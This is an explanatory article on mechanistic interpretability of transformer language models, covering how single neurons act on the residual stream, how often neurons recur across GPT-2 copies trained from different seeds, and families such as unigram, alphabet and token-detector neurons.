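# Prediction, suppression and token-class neurons in language models

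## What does a single neuron do inside a language model?

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Almost all current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass the text through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to a running total. Every layer contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron turns its input into a single number, then adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the running total.

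Some neurons have a function that a person can name. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied replications of GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI introduced in 2019. They found one neuron that fires when the previous word-piece contains a comma, and another that lowers the probability of years from 1700 to 2050. Some neurons had close counterparts in copies of the model from separate training runs. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network's behaviour from its weights and internal activity.

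### The path of one token

Before a language model processes the unfinished sentence "She was born in", a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries. A token is often a whole word, including the space before it, so " in" and "in" are separate entries. Gurnee and colleagues note that a common word often has four entries, because it can appear with or without the space and with or without a capital letter.

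An embedding matrix then supplies one vector for each token. In GPT-2 medium, the 24-layer version that Gurnee and colleagues studied most closely, this vector has 1,024 numbers, and the model adds a second vector for the token's position in the text. The result is the starting value of what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream, and the stream does no processing. Every layer computes something from it and adds the result back in:

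stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + feed-forward output

At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. Elhage and colleagues point out that information added by one layer stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. A layer can erase a word from the stream only by adding a vector that points away from it.

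The attention part of a layer moves information between positions. GPT-2 medium has 16 attention heads per layer, and each head takes a weighted average over the current and earlier positions, transforms it and adds the result to the current position's stream. At " in", a head might bring over information from " born", and without it the model would be less likely to predict a year. The feed-forward part, which contains the neurons, comes next and works on each position separately.

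Both parts receive a normalised copy of the stream. Layer norm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, and the model then applies a learned scale and shift. This keeps the size of the inputs steady from layer to layer, while the stream itself keeps accumulating without being normalised.

After the last layer comes one more layer norm, and then the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's vector with the normalised stream is that token's logit, its raw score. After "She was born in" one would expect high logits for " London" and " 1970", say, and a low one for " purple". The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

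p(next token) = softmax(W_U LayerNorm(x))

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 1 to a single token's logit multiplies its odds against every other token by about 2.7, but adding 1 to all 50,257 logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. A neuron that lowers the logits of year tokens by some amount therefore has the same effect on the probabilities as one that raises all the other logits by that amount. Distinguishing promotion from suppression requires a zero point, which Gurnee and colleagues set by centring the unembedding before they measure anything. A suppressing neuron is then one that lowers the logits of a small group of tokens and leaves most of the others roughly unchanged.

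The logits are also a sum, with one term for each component that has added to the stream, because the stream is itself a sum and the unembedding is linear. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write out this decomposition for attention heads and feed-forward layers in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. It is exact only if the scale factor of the final layer norm is treated as a constant. That factor depends on the whole stream, so a neuron's contribution to a logit shrinks when other components make the stream larger.

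### Input weights, activation, output weights

For a normalised stream vector x, the feed-forward layer (also known as the MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) computes

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

In GPT-2 medium W_in has 4,096 rows of 1,024 numbers, and W_out has 4,096 columns of the same length. The formula looks like one large operation on matrices, but it comes apart into 4,096 separate pieces, one per neuron:

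MLP(x) = b_out + the sum over all neurons j of σ(w_in,j · x + b_in,j) w_out,j

Each neuron j has one row of W_in, one bias and one column of W_out. The row contains its input weights w_in, which form a direction in the stream, and their dot product with x measures how far the current stream points in that direction. The bias is added to this dot product, so a neuron with a large negative bias stays inactive unless the match is strong. The activation function σ turns the total, called the pre-activation, into the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies its output weights, the column of W_out, by the activation and adds the result to the stream. Training fixes the weights and bias, so only the activation varies from one text to the next.

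The function σ in GPT-2 is the GeLU, short for Gaussian Error Linear Unit, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, define as

σ(z) = z Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z. *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) gives a plain reading of the formula. Suppose a neuron passes its input on unchanged if the input clears a threshold, and passes on zero otherwise, and suppose the threshold is itself a random draw from the standard normal distribution. The average output is then the GeLU. An older function, the ReLU, is the same thing with the threshold fixed at zero.

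The activation function is lopsided. At a pre-activation of 3, the activation is almost exactly 3, and it keeps growing without limit as the pre-activation rises. At −3 the activation is about −0.004, and its lowest value is about −0.17, at a pre-activation near −0.75. A neuron whose output weights raise the years can therefore raise them a great deal but can hardly lower them. To lower them strongly, the model needs a different neuron, with output weights that point the other way. This means we can reasonably label a GPT-2 neuron as promoting or suppressing from its output weights alone. The label is less reliable where activations can be large in both directions, as in the gated neurons of newer models such as Llama and Gemma, which Gerstner and Schütze (2025) analyse in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*.

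The activation function σ is also the reason to look at single neurons. Without it, one could rotate the 4,096 hidden values in any way and undo the rotation in W_out without changing the network's outputs, so no single hidden value would mean anything in particular. Because σ acts on each value separately, a rotation no longer cancels out. Ferrando and colleagues explain that this makes individual neurons more likely to have a meaning of their own. Many neurons still respond to several unrelated things, and interpretability researchers call these neurons polysemantic.

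### Two ways to describe a neuron

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) point out in *Neurons in Large Language Models* that one can interpret a neuron by finding when it activates or by interpreting the vector it adds to the residual stream. The first method requires running a lot of text through the model and recording what activates the neuron. The second needs no text, since multiplying the neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens' scores they raise or lower.

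Describing a neuron by its inputs can give a quite different picture from describing it by its outputs. In the 66-billion-parameter version of OPT, a model family from Meta, Voita and colleagues found a neuron that fires on " school", " School", " schools" and a few similar tokens. When it fires, it promotes tokens such as " girl", " boy" and " district", and most strongly suppresses the various forms of "school". Someone who saw only the output weights might well describe it as a neuron that suppresses "school", not one that detects it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports a similar gap for automatically written descriptions of a model's internal features. Descriptions based on the most strongly activating inputs were usually better at capturing what activates a feature, but generally worse at capturing its effect on the text the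 model generates.

Some neuron families are named for what activates them, such as neurons for particular tokens, letters, previous tokens and positions. Others are named for their output. Prediction neurons raise the scores of a small set of related tokens, suppression neurons lower the scores of such a set, and partition neurons raise one large part of the vocabulary and lower the rest. One neuron can therefore belong to a family of each kind. Describing a neuron by its output is more reliable late in the model. A neuron in the last layer can affect only the final scores, whereas the vector that an early neuron adds becomes input to every later layer, and those layers may transform it in ways that its direct effect on the logits does not show.

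### The same model from another seed

Training has to start from random weights. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) explains that if every neuron in a layer began with the same weights, they would all perform the same computation, and a layer of thousands would be no more useful than a layer of one. The random seed is the number that initializes the random number generator. Changing the seed changes the starting weights and usually the order of the training text, but not the architecture or the text itself. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2021) trained five copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, each from a different seed, for 400,000 steps on a public collection of web text. Gurnee and colleagues compared these copies.

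Neuron 57 of the first copy need not correspond to neuron 57 of the second, because a neuron's number is only its place in a list. If we swap neurons 57 and 912 within a layer, along with their input weights, biases and output weights, the sum given above has the same terms in a different order, and the model's outputs do not change. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about 10^3498 such reorderings for a small network with layers of 512 units, and observe that only the random seed determines which one a training run arrives at. For a single feed-forward layer of GPT-2 medium, the number of reorderings is 4,096 factorial, which has about 13,000 digits. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) proves that all the reorderings are equally likely if the starting weights in each layer are drawn independently from one distribution.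 So even if the second copy contained a perfect duplicate of neuron 57 in the same layer, the chance of finding it at number 57 would be 1 in 4,096.

To compare a neuron across two copies of a model, researchers have to search the second copy for the neuron that behaves most like it, and check that the match is closer than chance would produce. This search works even if the neurons are in a different order. But the second copy may not contain the same neurons at all, because training from a different starting point may divide the computation among the neurons differently.

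### Four senses of "universal"

According to *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), the universality hypothesis is that models trained independently on the same task converge on similar internal structures. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "similar".

| Sense | What two models have in common | Applied to "She was born in" |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The same outputs for the same inputs | Both give " 1970" the same probability |
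| Algorithmic | The same computational steps | Both raise the years first and lower them afterwards |
| Representational | The same information in their internal vectors | The stream in both encodes that a year may come next |
| Implementation | Individual components that do the same specialised job | Each has a neuron that lowers the years |

All four are matters of degree, even the first. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training followed much the same course in nearly every run, but the answers to multiple-choice questions agreed only moderately between seeds, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Model size seems to affect how similar the seeds become. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald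 and Pimentel, 2025) measured how far next-token probabilities differ between seeds during training. The probabilities first converge and then diverge, and later converge again only in larger models.

Models that agree in one sense can still differ in the others. Two programs can sort the same list by different methods, and research on toy networks has found more than one algorithm for the same task. Gurnee and colleagues mainly study implementation, and they vary the seed because they consider it the smallest possible change. If few neurons recur across seeds, even fewer should recur across architectures or training data.

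Their best-known result about output weights, however, concerns the proportions of neurons at each depth. In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons become increasingly common after about the halfway point, until suppression neurons abruptly take over at the end. Two models could share this pattern without having a single matching neuron. It is closer to the algorithmic sense than to the implementation sense, and evidence that individual neurons recur does not settle whether the pattern does too. Do separately trained language models promote words first and suppress them last? Is that order a rule of how transformers compute, or only a feature of the few model families in which researchers have looked for it?

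## How many neurons recur when the same model is trained again?

About one neuron in 24 in GPT-2 small, and about one in 80 in GPT-2 medium, has a close counterpart in copies of the same model that differ only in their random seed. Both figures come from Gurnee and colleagues, and they depend heavily on the similarity measure and the threshold for counting a match.

### Scoring a match

Gurnee and colleagues took one copy of GPT-2 medium, model a, as the reference and compared it with the other four, b to e. They ran the same 100 million tokens through every copy. The tokens came from the test portion of the Pile, a public collection of text that includes code and scientific abstracts as well as ordinary prose. Every neuron then has a list of 100 million activations, and two neurons from different copies behave alike if their lists rise and fall together. Pearson correlation measures this.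 For neurons i and j with activations v, means μ and standard deviations σ,

ρ(i, j) = average of (v_i − μ_i)(v_j − μ_j), divided by σ_i σ_j

The correlation is 1 if one list is a stretched or shifted version of the other, and near 0 if the two are unrelated. A neuron whose activation is always half its counterpart's is therefore a perfect match. The calculation doesn't use output weights, so two neurons could match perfectly and still push the logits in opposite directions.

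GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons, so each pair of copies has about 9.7 billion neuron pairs. At four bytes per number, the activations of a single copy would fill about 39 terabytes. (The paper's figure of 36 petabytes for two copies looks like a unit error.) The researchers therefore kept only running totals of each neuron's activations, their squares, and the products for every pair, which are enough to compute all the correlations.

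For each neuron in model a, they then took its highest correlation with any neuron in any layer of b, and did the same for c, d and e. Several neurons in a can share a best match in b.

The highest of 98,304 correlations is likely to be above zero even for a neuron with no real counterpart, so the score needs a baseline. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the activations of each layer in the other copy by a random matrix, which acts as an approximate rotation. Every entry of the rotated layer is a random mixture of all 4,096 neurons in that layer. Taken together, the mixtures contain the same information as the neurons, but no single mixture is a neuron. If models spread their information across a layer without regard to individual neurons, a search through the mixtures would find matches just as good. The excess correlation of a neuron is the amount by which real neurons do better:

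excess correlation = average over b, c, d and e of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a mixture)

As a toy example of the rotation, suppose a text has eight tokens, and a neuron in model a has activation 1 at the fourth token and 0 elsewhere. Model b has a layer of only two neurons: P, which has the same activations, and Q, which has activation 1 at the second token only. The neuron in a has a correlation of 1 with P. Rotating the layer by 45 degrees replaces P and Q with P + Q and P − Q, up to a constant factor, and their correlations with the neuron in a are 0.65 and 0.76. The higher of these is the baseline, so the excess for this pair of models is 1 − 0.76 = 0.24. The baseline falls quickly as the number of neurons in the layer grows. In a layer of 4,096 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, the best of 4,096 random mixtures would reach a correlation of only about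 0.06. Real neurons are correlated with one another, which raises the baseline.

With four comparison models, the calculation for one neuron might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | b | c | d | e | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best correlation with a neuron | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Best correlation with a mixture | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Difference | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

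Another neuron might also have matches at 0.81 but a baseline of 0.45, because almost any direction in the other models' layers picks up the same signal. Its excess correlation would be only 0.36.

### One to five per cent

Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, a threshold they say has no principled basis. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 neurons pass, or 1.27% (the paper prints 1.23%). The share is 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size from the research group EleutherAI. These two models have 36,864 neurons each, so the shares correspond to roughly 1,530 and 460 neurons.

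A different threshold would give quite different figures. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, which applied a similar test to GPT-2 small three-quarters of the way through training, found 11.33% of neurons above 0.4, 5.71% above 0.5 and 2.41% above 0.6. Raising the threshold by 0.1 roughly halves the count, and these figures show no natural boundary between universal neurons and the rest.

Averaging over four models could also hide the lack of a good match in one of them. A neuron with differences of 0.7 in three models and 0 in the fourth would still pass, with an average of 0.525. But this seems uncommon, since a neuron with a good match in one model usually has one in the others. Gurnee and colleagues measured the gap between each neuron's best match in its most favourable model and its best match in its least favourable one. The gap averaged 0.049 for all neurons and 0.105 for universal ones.

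A neuron's best match also tends to lie at a similar depth, although the search covered every layer. This fits the idea that neurons have different functions early and late in the model.

The neuron axes may still not be arbitrary for everything else, even though the share is low. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, applied a rotation test to 12 models from six families. They studied individual entries of the models' hidden states, not feed-forward neurons, and averaged over all entries instead of counting those above a threshold. They chose each match on some sentences and scored it on others, which guards against chance matches. Across pairs of models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap was tiny but positive in all 12 pairs. Two seeds of Pythia-160M had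 the highest correlation, 0.30, but the rotation reduced it by about as much as it did for models from different families. The effect should be weaker here than for neurons, because no activation function acts on the entries of the residual stream one at a time.

Gurnee and colleagues take the 1 to 5% result as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. The usual alternative is to learn the units, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. But in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the autoencoder's seed, and found that only 30% of the features were shared.

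*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) links the reproducible features to neurons. A transcoder is a similar network that learns to reproduce what a feed-forward layer computes. In one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B, most of the transcoder features that recurred across seeds corresponded to single neurons of the original model. A transcoder with a million features yielded only about 22,000 stable ones, close to the 20,480 that result from counting each of the layer's 10,240 neurons twice, once for each sign. These results are some evidence against the view that neurons are an arbitrary choice of axes, but both experiments keep the language model fixed and retrain only the tool, so they don't test whether a second language model would have the same neurons.

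### Rare, strong activation

Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons usually have larger weights than other neurons in the same layer. Because training penalises the sum of squared weights, the researchers infer that these neurons are important. Universal neurons also tend to have a large negative input bias, and their pre-activations are usually negative but occasionally strongly positive. The pre-activations of other neurons are much closer to a normal distribution, with a skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 3.

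Neurons at the other extreme are active on most tokens. Nearly all of them have input and output weights that point in almost opposite directions. They are mainly in the first quarter of the network, and their excess correlation is low.

Researchers expect a monosemantic neuron, one that responds to a single feature of the text, to be silent until that feature appears. Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why such neurons should be the ones that recur. First, earlier work on small networks found that the features with the most effect on the loss get their own neurons, and those features should be the same in models trained on the same data. Second, a neuron that responds to five unrelated features can recur only if another model combines the same five in one neuron, which is very unlikely if models group features more or less at random.

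However, part of the pattern may come from the measure. The combined activation of thousands of neurons tends towards a bell curve, so it cannot closely match rare spikes. The baseline is therefore likely to be low for neurons that fire rarely, which leaves more room for a high excess correlation.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, give an example that does not depend on this baseline. They used the activation of one Pythia-6.9B neuron, which responds to JavaScript and has a counterpart in OPT, to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection of code in several languages. This neuron reached an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect selection. Another neuron in the same model that also fires on JavaScript but has no counterpart scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random selection. This is one hand-picked pair, so it does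 not show how selective recurring neurons usually are.

### Near-duplicates

Some of the 1,253 universal neurons in GPT-2 medium share a function. Gurnee and colleagues found many groups whose members seem to respond to the same thing, including one group of 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. Since matches need not be one-to-one, every neuron in such a group can count as universal by matching the same neuron in another copy of the model.

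It is unclear why a model would use several neurons where one with larger output weights would do. The penalty on squared weights is a doubtful explanation. Two neurons with input and output weights of length 1 have squared weights that sum to 4, compared with 5 for a single neuron with input weights of length 1 and output weights of length 2. But a single neuron whose input and output weights both have length of about 1.4 gives roughly the same output, and its squared weights also sum to 4. Dropout, which randomly zeroes values during training to discourage reliance on any one of them, is another possible reason, but in these GPT-2 copies it acts on the output of the feed-forward layer and not on individual neurons, and Pythia-160M used no dropout.

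Gurnee and colleagues also suggest that some duplicates are leftovers from earlier in training. Another possibility is that the neurons agree only on common inputs and each respond to a different set of rarer ones. Several neurons with partly independent errors may also give a better estimate together than any one alone (a later section examines this idea). The researchers compared the neurons' weights and found very few literal copies, which favours the last two explanations.

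### Larger models

Gurnee and colleagues left open how model size affects the share of universal neurons. The share in GPT-2 small is more than three times that in GPT-2 medium, and the two models have the same training data, dropout rate and numerical precision. But size alone does not explain these differences, because Pythia-160M has as many layers and neurons as GPT-2 small, yet its share matches that of GPT-2 medium. Pythia-160M differs from GPT-2 small in its training text, precision, lack of dropout and position encoding, and Gurnee and colleagues did not test which of these matters. They did notice that the neurons in GPT-2 small have weights more similar to one another, and near-duplicates would raise its count of universal neurons.

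Dravid and colleagues used a different criterion, in which two neurons match if each is the other's most correlated neuron in the opposite model. This rule makes matches one-to-one, but it has no rotated baseline and no minimum correlation. To compare models with different tokenisers, they averaged activations over stretches of text whose boundaries both tokenisers share. They matched models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. The number of matches grew roughly as a power of the number of neurons, with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7, so doubling the neurons gives about 1.4 to 1.6 times as many matches. Larger models have more recurring neurons, but these make up a smaller share of the total.

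Models from different families also differ in training data and length of training. Dravid and colleagues therefore compared two seeds of Pythia at each of five sizes, all with the same data and number of steps:

| Pythia model | Neurons | Matches between two seeds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31M | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70M | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160M | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
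| 410M | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The fitted exponent is 0.68. Chance matches do not explain the trend, because pairs of untrained models of the same sizes gave only 51 to 143 matches. In pairs from different families, scrambling the order of the inputs for one model left roughly 20 to 100 matches. The shares are not comparable with those of Gurnee and colleagues, because the criterion here counts even a weak correlation as a match if neither neuron has a better partner. For Pythia-160M, this criterion gives 8.6% and theirs gives 1.26%.

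To explain the power law, Dravid and colleagues assume that a model has more features to represent than neurons, and that the importance of the r-th most important feature falls off as r^(−β), with β above 1. The model's capacity to give features clean neurons of their own is limited and proportional to its number of neurons, N. Making a feature cleaner helps less the cleaner it already is. The best allocation gives the most important features the cleanest neurons and leaves the features beyond some cutoff mixed together. The cutoff grows as N^(1/β), more slowly than N itself. Clean features are the ones that independent models share, so the number of recurring neurons grows at the same rate. An exponent of 0.68 would correspond to a β of about 1.5. But the fit is weak support for the theory, because the theory assumes a power law for importance to derive one for neurons, and nobody has measured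 β separately.

These results make a falling share in larger models more plausible, but they do not fully explain the GPT-2 results. When universal neurons are identified by excess correlation, GPT-2 medium has fewer than GPT-2 small in number as well as share (about 1,250 against 1,530), whereas Dravid and colleagues would predict a higher number. Measuring excess correlation across the five Pythia sizes would show whether GPT-2 small is unusual or the two criteria give different trends as models grow.

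### When the matches appear

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* tracked the five copies of GPT-2 small over 400,000 training steps. The share of neurons that were universal was 4.74% at step 100,000, 5.56% at step 200,000 and 5.71% at step 300,000. These shares are higher than the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues report for the same architecture, probably in part because the definition is looser. It requires a neuron to have an excess correlation above 0.5 with just one other model, rather than on average over four, and the reported share is an average over model pairs. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* also used only 5 million tokens.

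More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. The figure was above 90% in the last two layers, 10 and 11, and lowest from about layer 2 to layer 5. Some of the apparent losses may be small, since a neuron that slips from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as lost.

The first checkpoint came a quarter of the way through training, when most of the matches already existed, so these figures cannot show how universal neurons first form. Dravid and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models from before training onward. In the larger models, two seeds had more matching neurons very early in training than at the end. Between the two 160M models, the number of matches was 97 before training, 5,192 after 1,000 steps and 2,905 after 10,000, and it stayed near 3,200 from 25,000 steps on. For the 410M pair, it rose from 106 to 9,770, fell to 3,787 and settled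 near 5,200. Fehlauer and colleagues found that agreement between the output probabilities of different seeds also rose and then fell early in training.

### Removing the universal neurons

The same study of GPT-2 small also claims that universal neurons are causally important. When the researchers set the outputs of all universal neurons to zero, the next-token probabilities shifted substantially and the loss rose substantially. They report that zeroing all non-universal neurons had very little effect on either.

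This is hard to accept as it stands because the two groups differ so much in size. At 300,000 steps, about 2,100 of the 36,864 neurons are universal, which leaves roughly 34,800 in the comparison group. If the description is accurate, the researchers removed about 94% of the model's feed-forward neurons, including the most frequently active ones, and the predictions barely changed. That would be far more surprising than the result the paper emphasizes, but the paper does not discuss it. It also does not report the number of control neurons or include a control group of equal size. A fairer test would remove about 2,100 non-universal neurons from the same layers, with weights and activation rates similar to those of the universal neurons.

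When the researchers removed universal neurons one layer at a time, the first layer had a far larger effect than any deeper one. Many first-layer neurons respond to particular tokens, and all eleven later layers take the altered stream as input, so an early error can spread through the whole computation. The total effect of removing universal neurons could therefore be large even if the late layers, which contain the neurons that promote and suppress words, contribute little to it.

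If removing the late-layer neurons had only a small effect, that would not show that they do nothing. Gurnee and colleagues warn that removing a single neuron can mislead when similar neurons remain or when other neurons consistently cancel it out. Removing a whole group avoids the first problem but not the second. If a late layer contains some neurons that raise the probability of years and others that lower it, removing both could leave the probability of " 1970" almost unchanged.

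## Which recurring neurons respond to particular tokens, letters or positions?

Many of the GPT-2 neurons that recur across seeds respond to a particular token or letter, the previous token, or the position in the text. Most of these neurons are in the first few layers. Prediction and suppression neurons, which researchers identify by their output, are in the late layers.

Gurnee and colleagues looked through neurons with an excess correlation above 0.5 and guessed what activated them. They then wrote several hundred automated tests for such guesses. Each test labels every token in the text yes or no for a property such as "contains a digit" or "is all capitals". Some labels come from the vocabulary, and others from spaCy, a program that marks parts of speech and other grammatical properties.

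### Testing a label

The test measures how much of the variance in a neuron's activation disappears once the label is known. If a share β of the tokens has the label, then

share explained = 1 − [(1 − β) × variance without the label + β × variance with the label] / total variance

The result is 1 if the label fixes the activation exactly, and 0 if it is no help at all.

Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, of which 10 are " on" (the numbers are invented). A neuron's activation averages 2 on those 10 tokens, with a variance of 0.25, and averages 0 on the other 990, with a variance of 0.01. The total variance is 0.052, and the weighted variance within the two groups is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0124. The label "is the token ' on'" therefore explains 1 − 0.0124/0.052, or 76%, of the variance. The label "is a preposition" explains only 7% if it covers " on" and 90 other tokens on which the neuron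 is inactive.

The test is not very sensitive to rare triggers. If the same neuron also had an activation of 2 on one unrelated token in the text, the label " on" would still explain 71%. A neuron can therefore pass as an " on" neuron and still have other functions. This matters for the near-duplicates in GPT-2, which may respond alike to a common token but differently to rarer ones. Gurnee and colleagues call their grouping partial and describe the families qualitatively, so it is not a complete count.

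### Single tokens and letters

Unigram neurons are the most common family. Each is active almost whenever the model reads one specific word or word-piece, and rarely otherwise. They lie mostly in the first two layers, often with several near-duplicates for the same token. Because " on", "on", " On" and "On" are four separate vocabulary entries, a neuron for this word may respond to all of them or only to some. Gurnee and colleagues also distinguished whether a token such as "an" is a whole word, begins a longer word ("anagram") or continues one ("Gigantism"). Neurons that look like duplicates sometimes differ in which of these cases activate them.

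Alphabet neurons are a subclass. Each one activates most strongly on a token that consists of one particular letter, and less strongly on tokens that begin with that letter. GPT-2 medium has universal alphabet neurons for 18 of the 26 English letters.

A language model receives " token" as a single entry, so it has no direct access to the spelling. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, trained small classifiers to predict each letter of a token from its embedding alone. For Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, the classifiers predicted the first letter with over 80% accuracy and did worse on each later one. For Amber 6.7B, which has a much smaller vocabulary, they did far worse even on the first letter. A linear classifier failed, so the classifiers needed hidden layers. This suggests that in these models the embedding contains the first letter, but not in a form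 that a single neuron could easily read. An alphabet neuron could use the output of earlier components to turn this scattered information into one number for later layers.

Hiraoka and Inui also looked for neurons that help a model produce the right letter when it spells a word. These neurons were most common in the middle layers and near the end of the model. They were selected by their effect on the output, so they are probably not the same kind as GPT-2's alphabet neurons.

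### Token detectors in OPT

Voita and colleagues had found similar neurons a few months earlier, in OPT models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses the ReLU, so a neuron's activation is exactly zero unless its pre-activation is positive, and "active" needs no threshold. Over more than 5 million tokens of text, they counted a neuron as a token detector if it met three conditions:

1. Between one and five tokens account for at least 95% of the neuron's activations.
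2. Some of these tokens activate the neuron at least 95% of the times they appear.
3. The tokens that meet the second condition still account for at least 95% of the activations.

A neuron that is active on every " bank" but also on many other words would fail the first condition. One that is active on " bank" only in financial news would fail the second. The start-of-text marker did not count, because it causes most of the activations of many neurons.

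The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 token detectors, or about one in 440 of its neurons. Most of these detectors respond to variants of one word. For instance, a neuron in layer 5 detects " weather", " Weather", "weather" and "Weather".

Larger models have more token detectors and have them from the first layer, whereas in models below 13 billion parameters the number rises with depth and then falls. Each layer of the largest model covers at most about 1,500 tokens, but the layers together cover over 10,000, because each layer mostly detects tokens that earlier layers do not.

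The same early layers contain many "dead" neurons, which were never active in a sample of more than 20 million tokens. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of neurons are dead. Voita and colleagues suggest that because the number of words and short phrases is limited, a large model has enough early neurons for many of these words and phrases to have their own. Some dead neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample.

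The OPT results are independent of the GPT-2 ones, since a different group of researchers used a different test on different models. They show that the family recurs, but not that individual detectors do, because Voita and colleagues compared models of different sizes rather than models trained from different seeds. The 350-million-parameter OPT model is an exception. It has no dead neurons, and its early neurons are not selective for a few tokens. It applies layer norm after each attention and feed-forward block, while the other OPT models apply it before. If this difference is the cause, a small change in architecture is enough to remove the pattern.

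### Removing the current token

The stream at the token " weather" starts out as the embedding of " weather" (plus, in GPT-2 and OPT, a position vector). By the last layer it must yield a prediction of the next token. Voita and colleagues found that token detectors help remove the current token directly, rather than leaving it to fade as layers add other vectors. Over 80% of these neurons have output weights that point away from the tokens that activate them, compared with about half if the directions were random. The "weather" neuron raises " patterns" and " conditions", which are plausible next words, and lowers " weather" and " Weather".

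This may be partly because GPT-2 and OPT use the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. If the residual stream still consisted mainly of the embedding of " weather", then " weather" would tend to get a high logit, and the model would predict the word it had just read. Subtracting the embedding's direction from the stream prevents this.

Writing against the current token is different from suppressing a candidate for the next word. In "She was born in", a detector for " in" is active at the last token and writes against " in", which the model has already read. A late neuron that lowers the logits of years may be active at the same position, but it acts on words that could come next. Telling the two apart requires knowing what activates each neuron.

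Even then, it isn't certain that these neurons are removing the current token. Words rarely follow themselves, so lowering " weather" after " weather" also makes sense as a prediction about the next token. Another OPT neuron detects forms of "he", "him" and "himself", but the tokens it lowers most are forms of "his", which are not among its triggers. Grammar seems to explain this at least as well as removal does. A model with separate embedding and unembedding matrices would allow a cleaner test of whether the output weights point away from the token's input vector, its output vector or both.

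The 80% figure also concerns only the direction of the output weights, not how much information about the token is lost. That loss is easier to see in the residual stream. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They found that at the last token of names and multi-token words, information about the current and previous tokens disappears rapidly in the early layers, an effect they call token erasure. For example, Llama 2 splits "northeastern" into " n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and none of these pieces is useful once the model represents the word as a whole. The finding is consistent with active removal but does not identify the neurons responsible.

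The current token may remain recoverable in other models. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) tested BERT, an older Google model trained to fill in missing words. A trained transformation could recover most tokens from the vectors at every layer, though less reliably in deeper layers. BERT does not have to predict the next token at each position, so discarding the current one would help it less.

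### Previous tokens, grammar and topic

Gurnee and colleagues came across one neuron that is active when the previous token contains a comma, regardless of the current token. They then repeated the unigram tests with every label shifted by one position and found many more previous-token neurons, most often in layers 4 to 6 of GPT-2 medium's 24 (counting from 0). These lie deeper than unigram neurons, presumably because an attention head must first move information about the previous token to the current position.

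These neurons make experiments that remove parts of a model harder to interpret. If a researcher removes the comma neuron and the predictions hardly change, the neuron may still have a function, because a later attention head can attend to the comma itself.

Voita and colleagues found neurons in OPT that detect three-token sequences. They used similar criteria but allowed up to 50 sequences per neuron. The number of sequences detected by at least one neuron rises sharply at 30 billion parameters.

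Two other families of neurons respond to broader properties. Syntax neurons are active on grammatical features such as negation, plurals and verb forms, and occur throughout GPT-2 medium. Semantic neurons respond to a topic or setting. One is most active on places in Canada, another on places in Japan, and a third in medical abstracts. The automated tests probably miss many semantic neurons, because topics are harder to label than tokens.

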